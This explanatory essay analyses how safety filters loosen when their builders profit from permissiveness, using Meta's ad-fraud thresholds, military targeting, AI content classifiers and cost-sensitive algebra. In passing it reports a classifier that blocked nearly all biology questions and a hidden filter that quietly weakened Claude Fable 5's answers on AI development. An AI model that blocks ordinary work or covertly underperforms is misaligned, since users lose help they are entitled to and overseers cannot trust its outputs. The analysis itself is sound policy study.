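# When the party building the safety filter benefits from its permissiveness

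## What is a safety filter, and who gains when it lets more through?

A safety filter is any rule, classifier or review step that determines which requests, posts, advertisements, outputs or targets an AI system or online platform stops. (A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, usually by giving each one a score.) Advertising platforms use filters against fraud, and social networks use them against threats and abuse. AI companies use them to refuse help with weapons or hacking, and armies use them to rule out strikes on people who are not combatants. The organisation that designs and tunes a filter, called the builder, sets how strict it is, and often earns more, moves faster or keeps more customers when the filter stops less.

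Suppose an advertiser wants to promote an investment scheme on Facebook. According to *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the rulebook of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, review starts automatically before the ad runs, relies mainly on automated tools and usually ends within 24 hours. The tools check the ad's images, text and targeting, and the web page it links to. Before the auction in which advertisers bid for space, Meta's systems also estimate the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. In this example, the estimate is 80%.

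The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the two reporters' 2025 articles on Meta. According to internal documents behind those articles, Meta at the time banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. An advertiser scored at 80% could stay but had to pay more to win an auction. Meta's spokesman described the surcharge as a way to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta would have banned an advertiser scored at 96%, who could then have appealed by asking for another review. A user who loses money to the 80% advertiser has no close equivalent to that appeal, since he can report the ad only after he has seen it.

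### The threshold and its two errors

The 95% in this example is a threshold, the score at or above which a filter acts. Wherever the builder sets it, the filter still makes two kinds of error. A false positive is something harmless that the filter stops, such as an honest shop that loses its account. A false negative is something harmful that the filter lets through.

An invented example shows how the two trade off. Suppose 200 of 1,000 advertisers are frauds and the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the advertisers that score 80% are frauds. A hundred advertisers score 97%, 50 score 80%, 60 score 50%, another 100 score 20%, and the other 690 score about 2%.

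| Threshold | Advertisers stopped | Frauds among them | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 97 | 3 | 103 |
| 75% | 150 | 137 | 13 | 63 |
| 50% | 210 | 167 | 43 | 33 |
| 20% | 310 | 187 | 123 | 13 |

At a 95% threshold, the filter is almost never wrong when it acts, but it misses more than half of the frauds. Lowering the threshold to 50% catches 70 more frauds, but 40 more honest advertisers lose their accounts. Lowering it further to 20% catches only 20 more frauds, and another 80 honest advertisers lose their accounts. Which row is best depends on how much harm each error does, and a builder that weighs only its own costs may choose a different row from one that also counts the victims' losses.

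Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the same tradeoff in January 2025, when he announced that the company's content filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff," he said in a video transcribed by Hendrix (2025) in *Transcript*, but he added that Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

Safety filters usually score content by the probability that it is unsafe. Google's filters for its Gemini models block content on this basis, regardless of how severe the harm would be. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers, warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severe. A filter can therefore look strict because it blocks many doubtful items, yet still pass the rare one that would do the most harm.

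### Four roles

Four parties have a stake in where the threshold is set. The builder designs and tunes the filter. The deployer runs the filtered system and can often change the filter's settings. The customer wants something to get through, whether an ad, a post, an answer or a target. The person harmed is anyone hurt by a false negative. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between builder and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer" as a party that uses the system under its own authority.

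| Field | Builder | Deployer | Customer | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The platform | The same platform | The advertiser | The user who falls for the scam |
| Content moderation | The platform | The same platform | The user who posts, and the advertisers who fund the service | Whoever the post threatens or deceives |
| Military targeting | The army, or a contractor | The army | The commander who wants targets | The civilian whom the system takes for a fighter |
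| AI labs | The lab | The lab, or a company that builds on its model | The person or business that pays for answers | The victim of a misuse, sometimes the user |

With a looser filter, an advertising platform gets paid for ads that a stricter filter would have refused. Meta told investors that its efforts against illicit ads "adversely affect our revenue", according to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished. A social network gains engagement, because more posts stay up and people spend more time reading and answering them. The network then sells that attention to advertisers.

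A looser filter in military targeting produces more targets sooner. The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army developed for its offensive in Gaza, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024) summarises. Fortune (2024), citing the same investigation and its unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that people with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The scale runs opposite to the advertising one, because a high score permits a strike. The threshold protects people who score below it, so lowering it loosens the filter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, argues that a high threshold would reduce civilian deaths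 from mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

An AI lab gains a more usable product when its filter lets more through. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, and the system passed them to a less capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about a lab result or a symptom could then more often get help from the model they had chosen.

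AI is also the field where the filter's builder and its deployer are most often different parties. A company that builds an app on Gemini can set its own threshold in each of five categories, and since Gemini 2.5 these adjustable filters have been off by default. Google attributes the default to the models' "inherent safety", and it does not let deployers adjust some protections, such as those for child safety. Microsoft kept more control in early 2025. According to *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, every customer could change the severity thresholds but needed Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Under either arrangement, the public may encounter a different filter from the one the builder shipped.

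The people in the table's last column seldom know where the threshold is, let alone have a say in it. An advertiser whose account disappears notices at once and complains, while the victim of a false negative may never learn that a filter could have stopped what hurt them. Complaints to the builder therefore tend to come from people the filter blocked, even apart from any financial incentive to let more through.

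### What can loosen besides the threshold

The threshold attracts attention because it is a number, but at least five other parts of a filter can loosen while it stays the same: the written definition of a violation, the number of strikes an account may collect, the exemption list, the staffing of review, and the measure of success.

A safety filter needs a definition of what it should catch before it can score anything. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, the company's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation that Reuters saw. The scams that Meta left alone included promotions for fake concert tickets. Lowering the filter's threshold would not catch ads that the rules allow. In military targeting, a wider definition loosens the filter because more people count as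 targets. An officer who had worked with Lavender told the Guardian that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". In the passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, the officer said that a broader definition at times brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

Strikes are the violations a platform counts against an account before shutting it down. According to Meta's documents, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before being shut down, while some of the biggest spenders could get more than 500 strikes and stay. The classifier may be just as accurate for both groups, but the platform keeps doing business with these big spenders for longer after the classifier flags them.

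An exemption list names accounts or customers to whom the filter applies later, more weakly or not at all. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, published an opinion on cross-check, Meta's exemption list for posts. When a listed user's post appeared to break the rules, Meta left it up until further human review, and a decision could take more than five days on average. Meta's stated reason, that a second review prevents some mistakes, was fair. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes. But the Board found that Meta chose the protected users largely by business interest, and Meta gave the Board no evidence of tracking whether the second review made decisions more accurate. Filters can also be stricter with particular users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes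 temporarily making detection more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules.

Staffing matters because a flagged item that stays up until someone checks it has, for that time, passed through the filter. Staffing was the reason Cross-check had a backlog. Platforms are now replacing many of their human reviewers. Meta said in March 2026 that it would cut back on outside moderators in favour of AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By the middle of the year, language models had taken over half of its human review requests, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. TikTok plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, as RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026) noted in July. These changes do not necessarily make moderation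 looser. Meta credits language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, according to figures in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

That figure is a prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules. The same report also gives precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. In the invented table, the 95% threshold has the best precision, 97%, but also the most false negatives. A company that rewards its enforcement team only for precision therefore gives the team a reason to raise the threshold, while rewarding only low prevalence gives it a reason to lower the threshold. Staff can also try to influence the measurement directly. Reuters found that Meta employees repeated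 the searches that Japanese regulators were running in Meta's public ad database and deleted the scams that came up, to manage what they called "prevalence perception". Meta answers that the deleted ads also disappeared from its platforms, which is true but doesn't show how many other scams the regulators' searches would have missed.

### When looser is better, and when strictness pays

False positives hurt people too, so a looser filter is not always worse. An honest shop can lose its ad account and, with it, its customers, and a patient with a worrying test result may get a weaker answer than the best model could give. A builder can block less by moving the threshold, which reduces false positives but lets more dangerous uses through, or by improving the classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error. Outsiders see fewer refusals either way. Anthropic presents its biology update as mostly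 an improvement, with rules that describe harmless uses in more detail and a classifier that separates them better from dangerous ones. That may well be right, but the company gives a figure only for the drop in diversions, 85%. For dangerous uses, it reports only that the new classifier still "generally" fires. Neither a fall in blocking nor an announcement of greater accuracy is enough to show whether a builder gave in to its own interest.

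The builder can also benefit from a stricter filter. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that legitimate advertisers do not want scams around them, and a tighter fraud filter would recover its cost if enough of them would otherwise leave. Strictness can also allow an earlier release. Anthropic writes that starting with a very broad biology filter let it release Fable 5 to everyone else weeks or months sooner. A filter can also hinder competitors. Fable 5 launched with a hidden filter that weakened its answers on cutting-edge AI development, which critics read as a move against rival developers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company apologised and made the restriction visible.

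## How does the builder's gain change where the filter is set?

Whether a builder gains more from a strict filter or a loose one depends on how much of each error's cost it bears, and a little algebra makes the relation exact. It helps to start with what would be best for everyone together. An item, such as an ad or a request, arrives with some probability p of being harmful. If it passes and is harmful, it does harm H. If the filter blocks it and it was harmless, the loss is B, which includes the customer's loss as well as the builder's. Passing the item therefore costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

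p > B / (B + H)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version of this rule. If H is 100 and B is 10, the threshold is 10/110, or 9.1%. The filter should then block many items that are probably harmless, because a missed fraud does as much harm as ten wrongful blocks. Elkan points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

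Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on ambiguous evidence, leads to the same kind of rule. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes sensitivity, how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, how much evidence they require before acting. In a filter, the classifier determines sensitivity, and the threshold is the criterion. The best criterion depends on the payoffs and on how common harmful cases are (the base rate). The formula above omits the base rate only because p already accounts for it.

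### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule compares costs with a probability, so it works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who sees only a calibrated score can do no better than treat it as the true probability.

Many scores are not calibrated. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. The standard correction takes the logarithm of the odds that a score implies and divides it by a constant fitted to each model. Hu's constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Those constants turn a raw score of 95% into about 75% for OLMo and 58% for Llama, and a raw 5% into about 25%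 and 42%. A builder that applied the 9.1% threshold to raw scores would pass items scored 5%, which it should block because their corrected scores are above the threshold.

A score calibrated on one mix of content can also be wrong on another. Half the items in Hu's test were harmful. If only one in twenty were, and nothing else differed, Elkan's formula for a changed base rate would turn OLMo's corrected 75% into about 14%. An outsider who knows that a filter acts at a score of 95%, but not how the builder calibrated the score, therefore knows very little about how strict the filter is.

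Models trained specifically for moderation did better on average in Hu's tests. But accuracy and calibration don't always go together. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate moderation models, gave less reliable confidence estimates than a less conventional design.

### The builder's own threshold

Now suppose that the builder earns a margin m on every item it passes, harmful or not. Each harmless item it blocks costs it k in complaints and appeals. It also pays a share a of the harm from false negatives, for instance through fines or refunds. This is its liability share. Passing an item earns it m − paH on average, and blocking the item costs it (1 − p)k. It does better by blocking when

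p > (m + k) / (aH + k)

This is the earlier rule with m + k in place of B and aH − m in place of H. The margin loosens the filter because it increases the builder's loss from blocking an honest customer and offsets part of the builder's loss from serving a dishonest one.

The table applies the result to the 1,000 invented advertisers from the previous section, 200 of whom are frauds, with m = 2, k = 3, and H and B still at 100 and 10. The last column is the total cost of both errors to everyone, including the builder.

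| Liability share | Builder's threshold | Advertisers blocked | Frauds let through | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Never blocks | 0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 62.5% | 150 | 63 | 6,430 |
| 20% | 21.7% | 210 | 33 | 3,730 |
| 52% | 9.1% | 310 | 13 | 2,530 |
| 100% | 4.9% | 310 | 13 | 2,530 |

At a liability share of 5%, the builder makes a profit of 1,346, compared with the 946 it would make at society's threshold of 9.1%. The looser filter earns the builder an extra 400 and raises the total loss by 3,900.

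Below 2%, the builder makes money even on an advertiser it knows to be a fraud, because its share of the harm is smaller than its margin. Elkan calls a set of costs reasonable only if a wrong label costs more than the right one, and shows that otherwise the best policy can be to give every item the same label. Even if a better classifier identified all 200 frauds without error, the builder would still profit by keeping them.

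Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has its own interests and often knows more. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms for access to its users and can pay for audits to find the harmful firms. If those firms cannot pay for the damage they do and the platform has no liability either, the platform does not audit. When higher prices alone cannot keep harmful firms out, the platform audits only if its expected payout for a harmful firm exceeds the fee from that firm (aH > m in the notation used here).

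Making the builder pay for all the harm makes the filter too strict. A wrongful block costs 10 in the example, but the builder bears only 5 of that (its lost margin and the complaint), and the blocked customer bears the rest. At a 100% share, the builder would block an advertiser with a 7% chance of being a fraud, although passing that advertiser costs society 7 on average and blocking costs 9.3. (No advertiser in the table scores between 4.9% and 9.1%, so its last two rows show the same loss.) The builder's threshold matches society's at a share of 52%, a figure that depends entirely on the invented costs. Hua and Spier also find that full liability can lead to too much auditing, but for a different reason. The platform in their model ignores the profits of the harmful firms it removes, while they count those profits as part of social welfare.

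Elkan's example of a bank checking card payments shows how much the liability share can matter. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. Because it is liable for fraud, it loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment. It should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when that chance exceeds 3.8%. If the bank had no liability and also earned its 2% on fraudulent payments, the threshold for a $1,000 payment would rise to 100%.

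The same costs affect which classifier a builder chooses. Suppose that a fifth of all items are harmful and that a builder with a 5% liability share must use one of Hu's six models unmodified. Given Hu's error rates, the builder's cheapest choice is OLMo-2-7B, which wrongly flags 10% of harmless items but misses 54% of harmful ones. The model with the lowest cost to society is Qwen2.5-32B, which wrongly flags 19% of harmless items and misses 9% of harmful ones.

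### What a 95% threshold implies

The rule can also be used to infer the ratio of B to H from a threshold. If the threshold on a calibrated score is 95%, B/(B + H) must equal 0.95, so B is 19 times as large as H and one false positive counts as much as 19 false negatives. A 75% threshold implies a ratio of three to one, and a 50% threshold weights the two errors equally. These ratios describe how much each error counts and do not predict how many errors of each kind will occur. In the previous section's table, the 95% threshold produced 3 false positives and 103 false negatives.

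A ratio of 19 to 1 might be right for a permanent ban if the builder uses milder measures at lower scores, since an honest shop that loses its account may lose most of its customers. The ratio is harder to defend if a probable fraud that isn't banned can keep advertising as before. But the builder in the example would also choose 95% if it were only maximising profit and its liability share were about 2.3%. Anyone judging a rule like the one Meta used for banning advertisers therefore needs to know which losses the company counted and who bore them.

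### Revenue guardrails and surcharges

A revenue guardrail is a cap on how much income an enforcement team may cost the company. The 1,000 advertisers in the example bring in 2,000. If the company caps lost revenue at 200, the team can block 100 advertisers, and it will presumably choose the 100 that score 97%. The next group scores 80%. Blocking one advertiser from this group would prevent 80 in expected harm at an expected cost of 2 from wrongful blocks, for a net benefit of 78. The company forgoes that benefit to keep 2 in revenue.

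When a cap on lost revenue is binding, the threshold is set by how many advertisers the team can remove before reaching the cap. If a wave of fraud doubles the number of advertisers who score 97%, half of them stay because removing the rest would exceed the cap. The cap also gives the team a reason to remove small spenders first, because removing one large advertiser may use as much of the cap as removing fifty small ones.

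Some kind of limit is defensible, since a faulty update to a classifier could shut out thousands of honest businesses overnight. A cap on false positives would also guard against that, without protecting the income from frauds.

A builder can charge suspects more instead of blocking them, as Meta did with advertisers below its 95% threshold. A surcharge of s raises the builder's margin on a suspect to m + s and its threshold to (m + s + k)/(aH + k). At a 5% liability share, a surcharge of 3 is enough to raise the threshold from 62.5% to 100%, so the builder stops blocking altogether. Hua and Spier rule out such charges in their main model, but they note that a platform able to charge detected firms more would be more eager to keep them, and would have to bear more liability to have the same incentive to deter them.

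A surcharge can still reduce harm by driving frauds away, but it may drive away honest advertisers instead. In Hua and Spier's model, a higher price deters harmful firms only when they have less to gain from the platform than safe ones. A fraudster who never expects to compensate anyone may be able to outbid an honest shop. Suppose that 60 advertisers score 50%, and a surcharge drives away 15 of the 30 honest ones but only 5 of the 30 frauds. Having fewer frauds is a gain, but they now make up 25 of the remaining 40 advertisers, or 62.5%, and the builder earns more from each advertiser. A fair test of a surcharge would therefore count both the frauds and the honest advertisers it drives away.

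### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats each item as a separate sale, but most builders want repeat customers. If a defrauded user leaves the platform and the builder loses 10 in future profit, the threshold at a 5% liability share falls from 62.5% to 27.8%. Repeat business can also loosen a filter, because k rises if a wrongful block drives an honest advertiser away for good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Such harms are also less likely to damage a company's reputation.

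How well reputation works also depends on what users can see and refuse. On a marketplace, buyers who worry about bad sellers pay less, which reduces what the platform can charge. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary if buyers can observe how carefully the platform checks its sellers and take all the harm into account. The platform has less incentive to check if buyers cannot see the checking or if the harm falls on people other than the buyers. The incentive is weaker still on a social network, where people accept the ads along with the service.

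*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that rates its sellers. In one version, the platform earns more revenue as it gives good ratings to more bad sellers, even though this reduces the share of good sellers, until buyers lose so much trust that sales stop. In that version, reputation limits how dishonest the platform can profitably be, but that limit may be well above the level that is best for buyers.

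When the builder sells to a separate deployer, some of the builder's incentive to invest in safety has to come from the price it can charge. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the companies that deploy a model pay for its accidents and its provider does not. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model commands higher fees. But it has to share that benefit with its customers when they bargain over the fee, so it may invest too little. The deployers compete with each other and generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This favours markets only to a limited extent, because Tsoy does not model catastrophic risks and the deployers respond only to accidents that cost them something.

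Under the formula, the company's threshold is also furthest from society's when the risk is catastrophic. Harm varies from item to item, so the threshold should vary too, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes for costs in general. If an item could do harm of 1,000,000 and B is still 10, society's threshold is about 0.001%. A company with assets of 1,000 cannot pay more than 1,000, whatever a court orders, so even under full liability its threshold would be about 0.5%, some 500 times higher. Its managers might be more careful than this because they want the company to survive, but the company would still not bear the victims' losses beyond 1,000.

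The law can also require a builder to block something regardless of cost. Other legal duties depend on what the builder knows. Hua and Spier note that under the EU's Digital Services Act a platform may escape liability for illegal content it is unaware of, and they cite a warning that such protection gives platforms a reason not to look for it.

Staff may care about victims even when the company doesn't pay for the harm. If the people who set the threshold treated an extra 25% of the harm as though the company had to pay for it, a 5% liability share would have the same effect as a 30% share, and the threshold would fall from 62.5% to about 15%. A revenue guardrail would constrain these people, since a team that only wanted to maximise profit would need one less.

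Even a calibrated score leaves room for improvement, because calibration controls averages and not individual probabilities (*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, 2025). A hundred advertisers who score 20% might include 20 whom a human reviewer would quickly recognise as frauds and 80 who are plainly honest. In the example, society should be willing to pay up to 8 per advertiser for a review that separated them perfectly, because the best alternative, blocking them all, costs 8 each. A builder with a 5% liability share would pay at most 0.6, since it earns 1 per advertiser by passing them all and would earn 1.6 with only the frauds removed. Its gain from permissiveness therefore affects both where it sets the threshold and how much it spends on telling harmful items from harmless ones.

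Few builders are likely to calculate the threshold with a formula, and people are not good at finding it by instinct. Lynn and colleagues report that participants do not easily adjust their criterion when an experiment changes the rewards for each kind of error. The formulas are therefore better at predicting the direction in which money shifts the threshold than the exact threshold a company will choose.

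## How can a filter loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it?

A builder that never calculates a threshold still has to adjust it occasionally, mostly based on reports of the filter's mistakes. Most of these reports come from people the filter wrongly blocked, because victims of a missed fraud seldom know a filter was involved. Each review therefore tends to turn up more reasons to loosen the filter than to tighten it.

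The result can be calibration drift, a gradual change in how strict a filter is in practice that no single decision brings about.

### How small adjustments add up

Suppose a platform blocks advertisers whose fraud score is 50% or higher. The scores are calibrated, and a missed fraud does as much harm as a wrongful block, so 50% is the right threshold. Every quarter, 800 advertisers score in each five-point band from 45% up. Half of the honest advertisers whom the filter blocks complain, but the team receives reports about only 5% of the frauds it passes.

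At each quarterly review, the team counts the justified complaints from the five-point band just above the threshold and the fraud reports from the band just below it. If complaints outnumber fraud reports, the team raises the threshold by five points. The table shows six of the first nine reviews.

| Review | Threshold before | Justified complaints | Fraud reports | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
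| 1st | 50% | 190 | 19 | 55% |
| 3rd | 60% | 150 | 23 | 65% |
| 5th | 70% | 110 | 27 | 75% |
| 7th | 80% | 70 | 31 | 85% |
| 8th | 85% | 50 | 33 | 90% |
| 9th | 90% | 30 | 35 | 90% |

After two years the threshold has gone from 50% to 90%, and the filter passes 6,400 more advertisers a quarter, of whom 4,480 are frauds. Nobody mentioned revenue at any of the reviews, and the team could defend each change by pointing to the complaints.

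The team's mistake was to compare the number of complaints with the number of fraud reports, even though wrongful blocks were much more likely to be reported than missed frauds. At the first review, 190 complaints represented 380 wrongful blocks, and 19 reports represented 380 missed frauds. If the team had corrected for the difference in reporting rates, it would have left the threshold alone.

In the previous section's notation, if the builder hears about a share c of wrongful blocks and a share r of misses, the threshold drifts towards cB/(cB + rH), which is about 91% in this example. In the earlier case, where a missed fraud did ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, the right threshold was 9.1%, and the same imbalance in reporting would raise it to 50%.

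The team can estimate r by having people check a random sample of what the filter passed. The check takes reviewers' time and usually gives the team a reason to tighten the filter. A builder that earns more from a loose filter has little incentive to pay for the check, so its financial interest can contribute to the drift even if no one mentions that interest when discussing the threshold.

Lopsided feedback can also tighten a filter. One missed threat that ends up in the news may count for more than a thousand complaints about wrongful blocks, and a team that is held responsible only for the missed threats will probably block too much. A filter might loosen slowly for years and then tighten sharply in the week after such a story.

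### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a filter blocked 1,000 advertisers last spring and only 700 this spring. The team may have raised the threshold for blocking. Fraudsters may have changed their behaviour, so the filter's scores are no longer accurate. The company may have changed its definition of fraud. Or there may be fewer fraudsters, in which case the filter hasn't loosened. The builder can't tell which of these happened from the block count alone, but it can if it keeps the right records.

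| What changed | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The team blocks at 75% instead of 50% | A dated log of settings, and a rerun of today's filter on a stored sample from last year |
| Behaviour | Frauds copy the wording of honest ads and get lower scores | A new random sample, including passed ads, that reviewers judge by last year's definition |
| The definition of harm | The rules no longer cover fake concert tickets | Dated copies of the rules, and one sample that reviewers judge by both the old and the new version |

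The rerun also catches a retrained classifier that gives the same ads lower scores while the threshold stays where it was.

A filter can loosen because the mix of advertisers changes, even if the builder changes nothing. If the number of fraudulent advertisers doubles while the number of honest ones stays the same, and the classifier scores each kind as before, then one in three advertisers with a 20% score is now a fraud, instead of one in five. The builder didn't cause that change, but it is responsible for checking whether its scores are still accurate.

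A changed definition is the hardest of the three to notice from the builder's own statistics. If the rules stop counting fake tickets as fraud, the measured prevalence of fraud falls and the filter appears to have improved, even though the same ads are still running. A builder that narrows its definition should therefore keep measuring by the old one for a while and publish both figures.

### Why honest people misjudge

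The team in the invented example was impartial but had lopsided evidence. People with a stake in the answer can misjudge even balanced evidence, and several experiments suggest that they do so without noticing.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. Their own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

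An eight-point gap is modest, but these auditors had reasons to be careful. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had the title "Auditor independence and bias". The client was also imaginary and could not reward anyone. (Whether real auditors go easy on clients who pay them is a separate question with its own field evidence.)

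A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to. The 112 participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

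Some agents had a flat fee, some shared in the buyer's or seller's result, and some could win future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, but with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence is firmer that even agents on a flat fee leaned towards their own side, as they did both here and in a third experiment where everyone was paid that way. A builder that gives its safety team fixed salaries instead of bonuses may therefore have removed only part of the problem.

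Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiments risked punishment for fraud, and that agents may have stuck to their public position to look consistent. But they doubt that penalties would fully solve the problem, because a threat cannot correct a bias that people don't know they have. They add that auditors know their clients personally, while the investors who rely on an audit are strangers. Staff who tune a filter may be in a similar position if they hear regularly from the sales department and never meet a victim. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing.

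Earlier research had found the same self-serving bias in legal disputes, and a possible remedy. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a motorcycle accident, as plaintiff and defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs' predictions averaged $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. When students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap shrank to $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' previous work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because people expected it in their opponents and not in themselves.

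The size of such effects is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a related 1995 experiment that varied whether people learned their role before or after reading the case. As in the original, settlements were rarer when people knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the combined evidence favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful because the results pointed the same way.

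A filter team could use the same remedy by writing down the best evidence that its filter is already too loose before it raises the threshold. A classroom negotiation is weak evidence that this would work on a safety team, but the exercise takes almost no effort.

### Getting used to danger

Over a longer period, an organisation can get used to a danger it has seen many times. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 when rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (Meiksins, 1997) summarises her argument that engineers knew from earlier flights that the O-rings could be damaged. They assessed the damage by the accepted procedures and concluded, step by step, that the risk was acceptable because a second ring backed up the first.

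The engineers also tried repairs, including a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The repairs looked successful because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety norm become part of an organisation's routine.

A filter team can fall into the same habit. If it raises the threshold and no scandal follows, the new setting becomes normal, and the team compares its next proposal with that setting instead of the original one. If it never samples what the filter passes, the team may have even less warning than NASA did, because it has no evidence like the damaged O-rings the engineers could examine.

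Vaughan rejects the view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Meiksins finds her mostly persuasive, but objects that she often infers good faith from people following the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against the launch, and their managers then excluded them from the decision. There may have been more concern beforehand than Vaughan's account shows. The same objection applies to filters. Careful minutes of every threshold change would show that a team followed its procedure, but a team that wanted the extra revenue could have produced the same minutes.

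Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, puts more emphasis on competition. In his model, staff keep trying small variations in how they do their work. Management pushes them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save effort. Over time these pressures move the work towards the boundary of what is safe, and an ordinary variation can then carry it across. He cites the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where people in separate departments were each trying to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined.

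Several layers of protection can hide this kind of drift, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others catch what it misses. Suppose an ad must pass three filters, each of which independently misses 20% of frauds, so that together they miss 0.8%. If each team lets its own miss rate double to 40% because it trusts the other two, the combined rate rises eightfold to 6.4%.

Rasmussen doubts that a wider safety margin would help for long, because people adapt to it. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people who work near it. For a filter, that could mean putting an estimate of the harm the filter misses next to the complaint figures at every review.

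The main weakness of his account is its evidence. He draws on accident investigations, which cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressure and did not drift, or drifted without an accident. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the behaviour he described, but this shows only that his assumptions lead to his conclusion. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) calls the main tenets of "New View" safety thinking, a later school that draws on Rasmussen, "a collection of untested propositions". His model is a good guide to where a builder should look for drift, but it does not prove that a particular filter has drifted.

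### When is it capture?

When people find that a filter suits its builder, they often call it capture, meaning that a body meant to check others has come to serve their interests. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

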